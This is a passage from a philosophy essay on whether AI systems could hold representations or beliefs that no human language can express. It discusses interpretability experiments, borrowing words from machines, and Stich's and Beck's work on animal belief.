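Some evidence suggests that models respond to relations among their own states. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of Poland reached "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector partway through its processing. When they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams takes this as a hint that models use the offset between a country's vector and its capital's, which would satisfy the first half of the exploitation requirement.

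The second half depends on what the model's task is. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams follows Shea in using a model's training to determine which task counts, so his version of the theory is partly historical. Training on text alone rewards probable words, but later training on human ratings can reward an answer because it is true, which makes a model more likely to develop structures that track the world. A model trained only to predict text might also use facts about geography to predict sentences, including sentences by people who get the geography wrong.

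Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model exploits. The country and city names that most often appear together may not be those of countries and their capitals. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. An experimenter could shift a model's internal arrangement towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the most common word pairs, and see which change improved performance more. Better performance would mean more probable words for a model trained only on text, and more accurate answers for one trained on ratings.

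Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. They altered two models' activity for a city's name, moving it towards or away from what a probe associated with the city's real coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving it closer helped slightly. Williams points out that they did not test the rival correspondence with word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text.

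Like the researchers who studied the Othello model, Chen's team had to know the pattern in advance. If a structure corresponded to something nobody had a concept of, experimenters could still scramble the structure and see whether performance fell, which would show that the model used it. But they would have no independent pattern to move it towards.

### Structure without subject matter

Structural theories suggest how people might understand part of a content without being able to express the rest. Suppose researchers examine a network that operates a harbour gate and find twelve internal states in a ring, each of which tends to activate the next. They can describe the ring completely in mathematical terms. But the same description fits the months of the year, the hours on a clock face and twelve stages of the tide, so it is not a translation of a thought about any of them.

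The researchers now face Newman's problem. If all they know about the content is that twelve things stand in some relation that forms a ring, they know only that there are at least twelve things. The description becomes informative when they learn something about the relation, for example that the network's success depends on it.

That often settles which of two domains with the same structure the network represents. High tides are about twelve hours and twenty-five minutes apart, so they soon get out of step with the clock. If the gate works only when the network's states keep pace with the tide, those states represent the tide. Sometimes, though, the network might do equally well whichever of two things it represented. For example, the height of the water in the harbour and its depth over a fixed sill rise and fall together. The network's content may then be indeterminate, but it would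 not be alien, since English can express both candidates. If one candidate were familiar and the other alien, and nothing favoured either, the realist could not claim that the network had the alien content.

Content that someone knows only by its structure need not be alien either. A visitor with an unlabelled map of a foreign city's metro knows how the stations connect but not their names, although the residents could name them all. A little outside knowledge can also be enough to identify such content. Someone who learns that the robot's links stand for doors and that a stands for the lobby can work out that b stands for the room next to the lobby, and can then identify the other two.

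The case is harder when the things are familiar but the relation between them is not. A network might arrange well-known chemicals in an order that explains its success at some task, even though nobody can say what relation the order reflects. As with Cappelen and Dever's data-mining category, researchers could list every known case and still not know how to place a new one.

This would be untranslatable in principle only if the content includes something beyond the structure. Otherwise, a sufficiently long mathematical description expresses it, even if no one could grasp that description. Egan, in a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, would presumably see nothing further to translate, because she treats talk of what such structures represent as a gloss. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can reply that success depends on similarity to a particular part of the world, which is a fact about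 the system and not a gloss. But then the content includes which things and which relation the structure concerns, and the structure alone does not determine these. The realist has to explain whether causes, selection, the system's present task or something else determines them, and then show that no human word could come to express the same relation.

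## Whether human language could express whatever an alien mind represents

Even if a state's content does not depend on interpreters, people might be able to find or make a word for it. Speakers coin words, borrow them from one another and learn them from examples. A realist who believes in untranslatable content has to show that some content could not be expressed by any of these means. Thomas Nagel tried to make this possibility plausible by comparing human minds with simpler ones.

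### Nagel's argument from simpler minds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argued against the view that people could conceive of everything that exists. On this view, a person who has never seen snow may have no idea of it now and acquire one later, but nothing is permanently beyond minds of roughly the human kind. Nagel called the view a form of idealism because it limits what exists to what people can think about.

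Thomas Nagel's argument begins with people who have the permanent mental age of nine. They cannot understand many truths of mathematics, because they lack the concepts and could not learn them. If everyone in a community were like this, one of them might wrongly conclude that nothing lies beyond the community's concepts. We might be making the same mistake if we concluded that nothing lies beyond ours, since there might be beings whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass a nine-year-old's, and they might conceive of things that we never could.

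Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, argues that this does not refute the philosophers Nagel had in mind. They point out that anyone who speaks of inconceivable things has to use general ideas such as existence and truth. They then claim that these general ideas apply only to the kinds of things people have specific ideas of. Nagel does not say why anyone accepts this claim. Davidson, his main example of an idealist, accepted it because Tarski's test for a theory of truth relies on translation, but Nagel never discusses this reason. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism merely by explaining why it is natural to believe in free will.

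A philosopher in a community of nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's reasoning about Tarski and claim that nobody understands what it is for a sentence to be true unless someone can translate it into the community's language. The reasoning would be as good there as in Davidson's essay, but its conclusion would be false. Anyone who accepts the reasoning in our own case needs to explain what is different about us.

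Edward also argues that people might be able to express a truth that they could never understand. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests suggest the child never will. Yet the explanation contains only words that the child knows, such as "king" and "move". Davidson claimed that people could translate every truth into their own language, but not that they could understand every translation. Edward therefore thinks that Davidson could accept Nagel's superior beings and is not an idealist in Nagel's sense.

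One problem with this defence is that Davidson's interpreter is supposed to know what the speaker means, and someone who has a correct translation but could never understand it does not know this. The example may also depend on a fairly superficial limit. In Edward's *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child fails because the justification is too long to follow, but an idealised interpreter with unlimited concentration could presumably follow it.

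But the distinction between expressing and understanding also applies to Nagel's own example. His nine-year-olds could pick up the word "logarithm" from a visiting mathematician and say, correctly, that the logarithm of 100 is 2, without understanding what they had said. If they would still have expressed that claim, Nagel's example shows that there are limits to what a mind can grasp, but leaves open whether its language is limited in what it can express.

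### Borrowing words from aliens

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are facts that people could not represent in thought or language, even in principle. He sets aside facts that are merely too long to state. There are about 10^24 grains of sand on Earth, and nobody could live long enough to state the distance between each pair. But each distance is easy to state, so with enough time and memory a person could state them all.

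Hofweber identifies the more serious cases by imagining aliens who can represent a fact and have also mastered a human language. If they could not communicate it to people however hard they tried, the fact is ineffable in the sense that interests him.

Many apparent limits do not pass this test. Suppose that people can think about an individual object only if it has had some effect on them, and that a certain star is too far away to have had any. An alien who knows the star could tell people its name, which they could then use to talk about it. People today refer to Socrates in much the same way, through a chain of earlier speakers. Philosophers call this piggybacking. The aliens might also teach people a predicate, such as Hofweber's invented "is wallereanesfsa", for a property that no human has ever thought of.

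To piggyback on a machine's representations, people would only need to stipulate that a new word stands for whatever a certain state of the machine represents. It is hard to see what a machine could represent that people couldn't express this way. If people can borrow names for objects and properties, they could also name whole contents. They could call the content of an alien belief "Pete" and say that Pete is true. Since a claim and the claim that it is true always have the same truth value, they would have said something equivalent to what the alien believes.

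Hofweber thinks this is too superficial a way to defend the reach of human language, and he does not let people borrow names for facts or propositions. The restriction is reasonable, because someone who says "Pete is true", where "Pete" names a proposition, may have no idea what that proposition is about. But someone who borrows only a predicate may be nearly as ignorant. Whether piggybacking defeats the idea of untranslatable content depends on what people understand when they use a borrowed word.

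### Two kinds of deference

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of borrowing a word from a machine. Suppose a system's red light flashes whenever it detects a certain feature, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that feature. With semantic deference, the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". With metasemantic deference, the machine is only part of the explanation for how the word got its meaning. If the system picks out property P, "gloobish" simply means P.

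The two words would apply to different things if the machine had been different. Suppose that engineers had built it to detect salt. With semantic deference, "gloobish" would then have applied to seawater. With metasemantic deference, seawater (assuming that it lacks P) would still not have been gloobish in the word's actual sense, however the engineers had built the machine. Only the word introduced by metasemantic deference has the same content as the machine's state.

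Semantic deference is easy to achieve but gives people very little. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knows no Greek can then use "iliadic" to point to that content without grasping it, but she could already do that by quoting the Greek. A community that introduced "gloobish" in this way would likewise have only a convenient way of talking about its machine.

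Metasemantic deference would make the alien content part of human language, but Cappelen and Dever are not sure it would work. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them or thinking they know more, and a machine might not be a suitable object of respect or know anything. Human deference might also be the wrong kind of relation for acquiring alien meanings.

The worry about respect seems manageable. Doctors can name a disease after seeing a few patients, without respecting anyone's opinion of what the disease is. People could similarly treat the cases the machine flags as samples and intend "gloobish" to mean whatever property the machine is responding to in them.

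Whether the intention would succeed depends on what gives words their meanings. If causal interaction with other users is enough, Cappelen and Dever think people could borrow the word by interacting with the machine for a while. If meaning requires conventions of truthfulness and trust, borrowing may be impossible, since a machine may be unable to take part in such conventions. On Fodor's theory, "gloobish" might mean the flashing light and not P, just as the octopus's state seemed to mean the word "coconut" and not the fruit. A defender of piggybacking therefore needs a theory on which a speaker's intentions can make the word mean P rather than the light, although this problem is not specific to aliens.

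Even successful deference would not guarantee understanding. A patient who hears from her doctor that she has sarcoidosis can worry about sarcoidosis and tell her family about it, even if she cannot say how it differs from other lung diseases. Most philosophers would accept that her word means the same as her doctor's. But her doctor understands the word, while there might be no human who understands "gloobish".

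If deference failed, people could still look for contents of their own that usefully correspond to the alien ones. Cappelen and Dever compare this with describing a painting, which captures only part of what the painting represents. They also consider a speaker who can report pain but cannot express it the way "ouch" does. She could treat other people's "ouch" as if it meant "I am in pain". She would get something wrong, but she could understand much of what was going on around her.

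### Whether a borrowed name could supply a missing structure

Hofweber thinks the real threat of ineffability comes from structure. A name and a predicate are enough for "Socrates is wise", but "the match lit because someone struck it" uses "because" to join two whole sentences. Human languages have this device, but stating some facts might require another device that no human language has and no human mind could use. Aliens could not solve this by giving people a new name, because people would still lack the device.

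It may seem suspicious that nobody ever encounters ineffable facts. Hofweber suggests an explanation by analogy with arithmetic. Someone who knew only the whole numbers, positive and negative, and could only add, subtract and multiply them, would never arrive at one half. Every calculation would give another whole number, so they would naturally think there were no other numbers. Human thought might be closed in a similar way. People who can represent an event can usually represent its cause, and those who can represent a fact can usually represent its explanation. There might therefore be many ineffable facts that are never the answer to a question people ask.

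If this is right, inexpressible content in machines is less likely. People can describe what a machine does, and on Shea's theory the content of its states helps to explain why it succeeds. If people can state the explanation of whatever they can describe, they can state that content too. Hofweber claims only that human thought is closed for the most part, so there could be exceptions, but a realist would need a reason to expect one here.

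Eklund has explored what an alien structure might be in the most detail. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, he imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but none of their words is a name, a predicate or anything else that linguists would recognise. The explorer learned their language by living among them, and taught some of them her own. Those she taught learned when to utter its sentences, but could not believe that the world contained the things required for its sentences to be true, such as objects with properties.

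Unusual grammar alone does not make a language alien. Eklund describes a language whose sentences consist of two predicates side by side, so that "cat dog" might be true if there were exactly as many cats as dogs. The language has no word for "equally many", but its sentences still seem to express a familiar relation between two kinds of thing. Mahant describes a general version of this doubt, the disguise objection, which holds that if English can paraphrase the sentences of a strange language, the language may only be a familiar one in disguise. Eklund rejects the objection but agrees that grammatical differences alone are not enough.

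An alien word might stand for something that no name could refer to. Gottlob Frege thought that human predicates already do this, such as the predicate in "Bucephalus is a horse". The usual reply is that "the referent of that predicate" seems to refer to what the predicate stands for. Eklund acknowledges that the same reply applies to alien words, since for any expression e people can say "the referent of e". Piggybacking therefore looks difficult to prevent if it only has to achieve reference.

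### Describing and presenting

Eklund answers in *Alien Structure* (2024) that people might describe an alien structure without being able to present it. As Richardson explains in *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026), describing the structure means saying something true about it, for example that it corresponds to words that are neither names nor predicates. Presenting it means representing it with a sentence whose own structure matches it in the right way. If someone stipulates that the letter "A" means the same as "Socrates is wise", both are true in the same circumstances, but only the longer sentence shows an object having a property. Eklund argues that if people borrowed a word from angels, they could refer to what the angels represent but would not represent it as the angels do.

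Richardson replies that people could borrow the structure as well. Someone could decide that the crossbar of the letter "A" stands for Socrates, that the rest of the letter stands for wisdom, and that joining them represents Socrates as wise. The letter would then display everything the longer sentence does. People might also, by stipulation, give a borrowed word a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien expression a good match for reality.

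The stipulation about the letter works because we already know which structure the letter is supposed to display. Nobody could assign the letter's parts in this way if the structure were alien. Richardson concedes that he cannot construct the match between logical forms, because he would have to describe the alien structure in his own terms. He also accepts that the stipulation may be impossible in practice, but sees nothing that would make it impossible in principle. That is a fair challenge to Eklund, who needs to say what the obstacle is, but it doesn't show that a speaker can give a word a structure merely by announcing that the word has it.

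Richardson's positive proposal is more persuasive. He attributes alienness to the mental abilities a language requires rather than to the language itself. On one account, a person understands a sentence by knowing that it has a certain meaning. On another, she understands it only if hearing it leads her directly to entertain or believe what it says. Richardson thinks that people could understand an alien language in the first way but probably not in the second, direct way. He therefore calls a language alien if understanding all of it directly requires cognitive resources that people do not use to understand familiar languages directly, or uses familiar resources in a fundamentally different way.

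Understanding a word indirectly may amount to very little. A person who knows no Greek can know that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, but if that counts as understanding, it is too easy to be worth much. Better evidence of understanding is the ability to draw conclusions with the word, apply it to new cases and notice mistakes in using it.

Richardson's definition of an alien language also covers some languages that people might understand quite well. He gives the example of a language that one can understand directly only by forming mental images. If people do not need images to understand English, this language is alien by his definition, even if people are good at forming images.

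Stipulations can give a public word its meaning because other speakers take them up and the word has causal connections with the world, but it is less clear that a person could acquire a thought by stipulation. Richardson therefore allows that there may be things no human mind could represent, even if human language could represent anything that any language can.

### Whether "everything" already means everything people can say

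Hofweber himself concludes that nothing is ineffable. His argument concerns sentences such as "Ann said that it is raining". According to a common view, "that it is raining" refers to a proposition, which exists whether or not anyone expresses it. If so, Hofweber thinks we should expect there to be propositions that humans cannot represent, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our minds, which evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, could represent them all. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and some other creature might similarly be able to represent things that we cannot.

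Hofweber prefers the view that in "Ann said that it is raining", the clause "that it is raining" specifies what Ann said without referring to any entity. He must then explain why "Ann said something" follows. He points out that if his daughter wants a unicorn, she wants something, although there are no unicorns. He concludes that "something" has a use on which "Ann said something" amounts to a very long disjunction, that Ann said that it is raining, or that snow is white, or that grass is green, and so on through all the sentences of the speaker's language. "Every truth is expressible" similarly becomes a very long conjunction, with a clause for each sentence of the speaker's language. Each clause is true because the speaker can express what her own sentences express.

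The argument leads to a conclusion like Davidson's without relying on a theory of interpretation. It also implies that no creature could represent facts that humans cannot. Hofweber says that if a thought has content, people can think something with the same content, so a thought they cannot translate has no content.

Nagel's nine-year-olds make this hard to accept as an answer to the realist. If Hofweber is right about "every", one of them could truly say "every truth is expressible", although the visiting mathematician can express truths that they cannot. So the truth of that sentence in a speaker's language shows little about whether others can express truths that the speaker cannot. Hofweber would say that we cannot even state the corresponding limitation in our own case, but a realist can describe much of it in terms of states and the conditions they track. The controller in the brewery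 may be tuned to a condition that no English expression stands for. According to teleosemantics, its state can then be false, so it has content. How English speakers use "every" does not seem to be the right kind of evidence that this state is never false.

Hofweber regards the question about that-clauses as largely empirical, so his conclusion depends on a theory of language that might turn out to be wrong.

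### The argument from counting

Hofweber considers one version of the argument that there are more contents than sentences. For every real number, there is the fact that it is a real number. The sentences of any human language could be put in a numbered list, but the real numbers could not, so there are more such facts than sentences. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models and propose a way to search for distinctions in the models that have no human counterpart.

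A property of a model's internal states can be treated as the set of states that have it. The property of having a certain unit switched on, for example, is the set of states in which that unit is on. The finite descriptions in any fixed notation can be put in a single infinite list. If there are infinitely many possible states, a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that no such list can include every set of states. Some properties therefore have no finite description in that notation.

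Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has only finitely many states. The argument then concerns how long the descriptions have to be, and a small example shows how. Ten units that are each either on or off have

2^10 = 1,024 states.

A set may include or leave out each of these states, so there are

2^1,024 ≈ 1.8 × 10^308 sets of states.

An alphabet of 26 letters and a space has 27 characters. The number of strings of up to 100 characters is

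27 + 27^2 + … + 27^100 ≈ 1.4 × 10^143.

Even if every string described a different set, fewer than one set in 10^165 would have a description of this length.

The gap closes quickly if the descriptions can be longer. There are more strings of up to 216 characters, about three lines of print, than there are sets. Anyone could specify a set on a single page by going through the 1,024 states in a fixed order and writing 1 for each state in the set and 0 for each of the others. Nobody could write out such a list for a large model, because 4,096 activations of 16 bits each have as many as 2^65,536 states. But this is the kind of limit that Hofweber illustrated with grains of sand, and more time and memory would overcome it.

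Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not show that any system uses a distinction that people cannot express. Most sets of states are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if the model reliably uses it. If a model treats some states differently from others, its weights determine which ones, and a copy of the weights is a finite description of how it does so. So in the infinite version of the argument, no machine with a finite program could use the sets that lack a finite description.

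A set of internal states also belongs with the vehicle, not the content. In the network of ten units, a set of 517 states with no obvious pattern might represent that a door is open, which human language can easily express. The set of states in which the third unit is on is easy to describe, but it might represent something that no human expression stands for. Counting a system's sets of states therefore cannot show how many of its contents are expressible.

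Counting the states does not support the argument either, because any physical machine has a finite number of states and there are infinitely many possible English strings. Three-character strings would be more than enough to give each of the 1,024 states a different name.

Finally, the argument assumes that each string keeps a fixed meaning. In the infinite case, any given notation fails to describe some sets, but it does not follow that there is a set that no notation could describe. A teacher who knew only ten names could not give every child in a large school a different one, but she could call any particular child "Ann". Similarly, if people can single out one of a machine's states, they can introduce a word for whatever that state represents. They do not need a description, so it does not matter whether a short one exists. Hofweber makes a related reply to the argument about real numbers.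 The sentence "it is a real number" can express a different fact for every number that "it" might refer to, so the number of sentences does not limit the number of facts that people could express.

### What deference leaves out of reach

None of these arguments counts against the middle degree of alienness, which is content that no existing human expression has but that people might learn from examples. The brewery controller and the data-mining system could both have such content.

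The claim that some content is untranslatable in principle is much harder to defend, partly because of the theories realists most often rely on. On Fodor's theory and most versions of teleosemantics, any word that referred to what a machine's state represents would translate that state, even if nobody understood the word. A realist would therefore have to show that no human word could ever refer to the property the state represents, not just that the property is very unfamiliar.

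A realist could adopt a stricter standard, on which a translation must also capture how the alien thinks of the thing. "Gloobish" would then fall short, because a person using the word would not think of the property as the alien does, just as someone who has only heard of logarithms does not think of them as a mathematician does. But the realist would also have to show that no amount of study could lead people to think of the property in the alien's way. Edward's chess example does not show this about concepts, and Nagel's comparison makes it plausible but does not establish it. The best remaining candidate is a thought whose structure human minds cannot use. Nobody has described such a thought, but that is what we should expect if any exist.

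The most severe form of alienness that has much support is therefore a limit on understanding. Suppose the community with the falling lifespans adopts the word "gloobish" for the factor its system has found, and the word does refer to that factor. Doctors could ask the system which patients are gloobish, move them to another ward and find that they live longer. They could correctly say that a patient was gloobish, and the sentence might have exactly the content of the machine's state. But if the system broke down, they might be unable to tell whether the next patient was gloobish, or what would have to change for the patient to stop being gloobish. They would have a translation of the machine's state but lack the knowledge of its meaning that Davidson expected an interpreter to have.

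## When an untranslatable representation is a belief

A camera's edge detector represents edges, but it does not believe anything. Theories of content such as Fodor's and Millikan's apply to detectors and frogs as well as to people, so a realist who wants to refute Davidson must also say what would make a state with inexpressible content a belief.

### What a belief has to do

People can have a content in mind without believing it. A brewer, for example, may suppose that a tank is leaking to work out what would follow. The controller that learned to detect K, a pattern in a fermentation tank that no human expression stands for, cannot merely consider whether K holds. When its internal state R is active, it slows the stirrer.

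A belief must also be available for many different inferences. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used this requirement to separate beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. In experiments by the vision researcher Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in each person's visual system presumably represented how far out of line the dots were, and that state led to a belief about depth. But the person could not report the misalignment or use it to reason about anything else.

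Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help support any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a woman's brain stores a rule of English grammar, and she believes the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken if English has this rule. The stored rule will not lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she probably would conclude this if a colleague convinced her that English has the rule.

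Stich also thought that people can normally become conscious of what they believe. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, points out that conscious access and inference need not occur together, since someone might be able to bring the rule to mind and judge it correct but still not draw the conclusion about Chomsky. In machines, inference is easier to test than conscious access because the test does not require knowing whether they are conscious.

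Thoughts also seem to have parts that can recombine. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for any object b they can think about. Philosophers call this the generality constraint. A brewer who can think that tank 4 is leaking and that tank 7 is full can also think that tank 7 is leaking. A state that could represent K only in the one tank its sensors monitor would not meet the constraint.

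Finally, beliefs guide action together with desires and other beliefs, so a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich 1979) describes a hungry dog that believes there is a meaty bone in the next room. The dog may go and get the bone, but perhaps not if it also believes it would get an electric shock there. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

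Suppose the brewery replaces its controller with a system that also orders supplies, plans deliveries and answers the staff's questions. It can represent K in any tank, and can work out what would happen if K occurred, without changing anything in the brewery. It slows the stirrer in a K tank when the aim is to save the batch, but speeds it up when the staff want a spoiled batch for a training course. When it expects K next week, it postpones a delivery. A state that represented tank 4 as being K would then plausibly be a belief. The staff could say which tank the belief was about, but not what the system believed about it.

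### Shared reasoning without shared concepts

An interpretationist may have no objection so far. To count the postponed delivery as the result of an inference, and not just as one event that followed another, the staff must find that the system's other beliefs support its conclusion. To count the change in stirring as an action, they must see what the system is trying to achieve. In both cases they have to treat it as largely rational by their own standards, which is half of what the principle of charity requires. Davidson thought that an interpreter can make sense of any attitudes that are rational by the interpreter's own standards. If he was right, a state can become a belief only by becoming interpretable.

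A realist can reply that people may share a form of inference with a machine without sharing its concepts. The new system might reason as follows:

1. If a tank is K, slower stirring will save the batch.
2. Tank 4 is K.
3. Therefore slower stirring will save the batch in tank 4.

Anyone can see that this is valid without knowing what K is, just as a student can check an argument full of invented words. Decisions can be checked in the same way. If slower stirring is worthwhile only when K is more likely than not, a system that slows the stirrer only then is choosing sensibly. Rationality depends on how contents fit together, and many different contents can fit together in the same way.

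But some inferences depend on more than form. The inference from "tank 4 contains ale" to "tank 4 contains beer" depends on what ale and beer are. The system will presumably make many such inferences between K and familiar things like temperature, acidity and the age of the yeast. The more of these inferences the staff learn, the better they can use the word "K", and they may gain a word for something they previously had no way to express. But they might learn all of them and still be unable to recognise K in a new tank.

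The realist could instead suppose that K is connected mainly with other alien properties. That would make K harder to learn, but it would also leave the staff with little reason to think that the system was reasoning about K. More familiar connections make it easier to show that a representation is a belief, but they also let people find out more about its content. This makes it very hard to exhibit an untranslatable belief. It does not show that there are none, because a system could reason well with a whole family of alien concepts even if nobody could recognise it as reasoning.

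### The dog and the bone

Some animals seem to meet several of these conditions without having a language, so they are a good test of whether belief requires content that people can state.

Davidson denied that creatures without speech have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discussed Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a different tree, but the dog barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson thought that such questions have no good answer for a creature without speech. He added that believing something about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they can burn.

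His main argument was again that a believer needs language to understand that it could be mistaken. Being surprised to find no coin in one's pocket, for example, requires the concept of belief. *Animal Belief* (2000) finds his argument inadequate but defends the same conclusion, arguing that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, object that such arguments over-intellectualise belief even in people. They propose four criteria instead. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), the first is flexible use of information about the world, and chimpanzees, scrub jays and crows are among the animals that have beliefs.

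Newen and Starzak seem right about this, since people form beliefs all day without considering that they might be wrong. But even if Davidson was right, his requirement would not rule out alien beliefs. The brewery's new system answers questions in English, and it might be able to say that it had been wrong about a delivery. It could then have the concept of belief and also have a belief about tank 4 that neither it nor anyone else could put into English.

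Stich uses an example much like Davidson's. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at the same spot. If we say Fido believes there is a bone there, we credit him with the concept of a bone. But Fido does not know what bones do in a body, would ignore a blue whale's collarbone, and could not tell a real bone from a well-flavoured plastic one. We would not say that a person this ignorant, with no prospect of learning, had beliefs about bones.

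The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that animals have their own concepts, which apply to roughly the same things as ours, and that generations of research might reveal exactly what a dog believes. Stich replied that research would not help. Psychologists might discover every combination of shape, texture and surface molecules that makes Fido respond as he does to bones. But it would be even less plausible to say that Fido believes an object with those molecules is in front of him, since nobody could believe that without knowing some chemistry.

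Stich attributed the difficulty to how people assign contents. They are comfortable assigning a specific content only to someone whose related beliefs largely match their own. He quoted Davidson's similar point about ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they did not think of the earth as a large, cool, solid body that circles a star, it becomes less clear that they were thinking about the earth at all. Davidson held that the believer needs a background of true beliefs. Stich thought the background must instead be shared with the interpreter, because someone who lacks most of our beliefs is just as hard to interpret, even if they hold no false ones.

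Stich did not conclude that Fido has no beliefs. If every belief had to have a content that we can specify, a scientist of the distant future explaining a theory unlike any we know would not be expressing beliefs, which Stich found absurd. He thought that the ordinary concept of belief combines a role in perception, inference and action with a content that we can state. Creatures or machines whose stores of belief were organised very differently from ours could have states with the role but without such a content, and the ordinary concept does not settle whether those states are beliefs. On whether animals have beliefs, he ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

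One reason for his hesitation was that a belief without a specifiable content seems to have no truth value. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether its owner reasons in ways that tend to preserve truth, and much of what we mean by rationality is lost. But this follows only if a state has no content beyond what we can specify, and a realist denies that. On Millikan's theory, for instance, Fido's state could be false when he digs up a plastic bone, whether or not any English sentence captures what would make it true. The realist can therefore say that a state with the right role and a content of its own is a belief, even if nobody can say which belief it is. (The future scientist is weaker support for alien beliefs, since she presumably learned her theory from someone and could teach it.)

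### Thoughts that are not built like sentences

Philosophers disagree about why no one can say exactly what animals think, if animals do have thoughts. Armstrong blamed our ignorance, and Stich blamed the difference between animals' beliefs and ours. One could also argue, as Quine did about foreign languages, that many translations would be equally good, so there is no exact content to state. In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), Jacob Beck instead argues that the reason is the format of animals' thoughts, meaning the way they are built from their parts. He later wrote a short version for general readers.

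*Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck 2019) begins with Sarah, a chimpanzee who took part in research for most of her life. When researchers showed her a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick rather than a key, and when the person was stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others doubted that these human concepts captured how Sarah saw things, and hundreds of later studies have not ended the disagreement. Teaching Sarah a simple language did not settle it either, because people then had to work out what her words meant.

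Beck argues that we can translate sentences only because we can translate the words in them. If the parts of an animal's thoughts do not correspond to words, we cannot translate the thoughts in this way. He compares the problem with translating the *Mona Lisa* into words. "A woman smirking slyly" fits countless other smiles. A list of the colour at every point would be more exact, but it would describe how to reproduce the painting rather than what it depicts, which is a woman and not a collection of coloured points. He concludes that we can approximate what animals think but cannot state it precisely.

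Experiments on approximate magnitudes give this idea some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* cites Beck's 2012 argument, based on pigeons' ability to compare quantities, that some content is nonconceptual. Pigeons represent numbers approximately, and how well they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. Suppose a pigeon needs a ratio of at least 1.2. It can tell 20 pecks from 30 and 22 from 33, because both ratios are 1.5, but it cannot tell 20 from 22, because that ratio is 1.1.

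If the pigeon's thoughts were that 20 is fewer than 30 and that 22 is fewer than 33, the generality constraint would imply that it could also think that 20 is fewer than 22. It shows no sign of being able to. A person who cannot tell which of two distant stars is brighter can still wonder about it and look for an instrument, but nothing comparable seems to be true of the pigeon. So it is more plausible that "20" and "22" do not express what the pigeon represents than that the pigeon can think that 20 is fewer than 22 but cannot find out whether it is true.

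Representations in different formats can have the same content. A map and a sentence, for example, can both represent a church as being north of a bridge. But the map must also show some distance between the church and the bridge, whereas the sentence can leave the distance out. Format can therefore affect which contents a state can carry. The pigeon's state seems to be an example, because it represents a rough quantity and cannot represent an exact one.

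Even so, the pigeon's content may not be very alien, since "about twenty" is a fair approximation of it. Crelier (2020) uses Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought and describing it to argue that human language can express animals' thoughts. People also estimate numbers at a glance in much the way pigeons do, so someone could point to a flock of birds and say "about that many". She would be using her own approximate representation to convey what the numeral leaves out. A machine might use a format with no human counterpart, and then nobody could convey its content this way.

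Such a format would cause the realist another problem, however. The pigeon's thoughts fail to recombine, which is evidence that English numerals do not express them. But if beliefs must satisfy the generality constraint, the same failure implies that the pigeon's state is not a belief. The brewery system's representation of K does recombine freely, so the system can represent tank 4 as K and tank 7 as not K. But this also makes K easy to borrow, because "K" fits into an English sentence just where "leaking" does. An alien format would make borrowing harder but would weaken the claim that the state is a belief. A realist could relax the generality constraint, which seems reasonable up to a point, because people's rough estimates of number play a part in their reasoning and choices.

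### Belief in language models

Language models produce sentences, so the difficulty with Fido does not arise for them in the same form. People can usually say what a model's output means, but whether the model believes it is a separate question.

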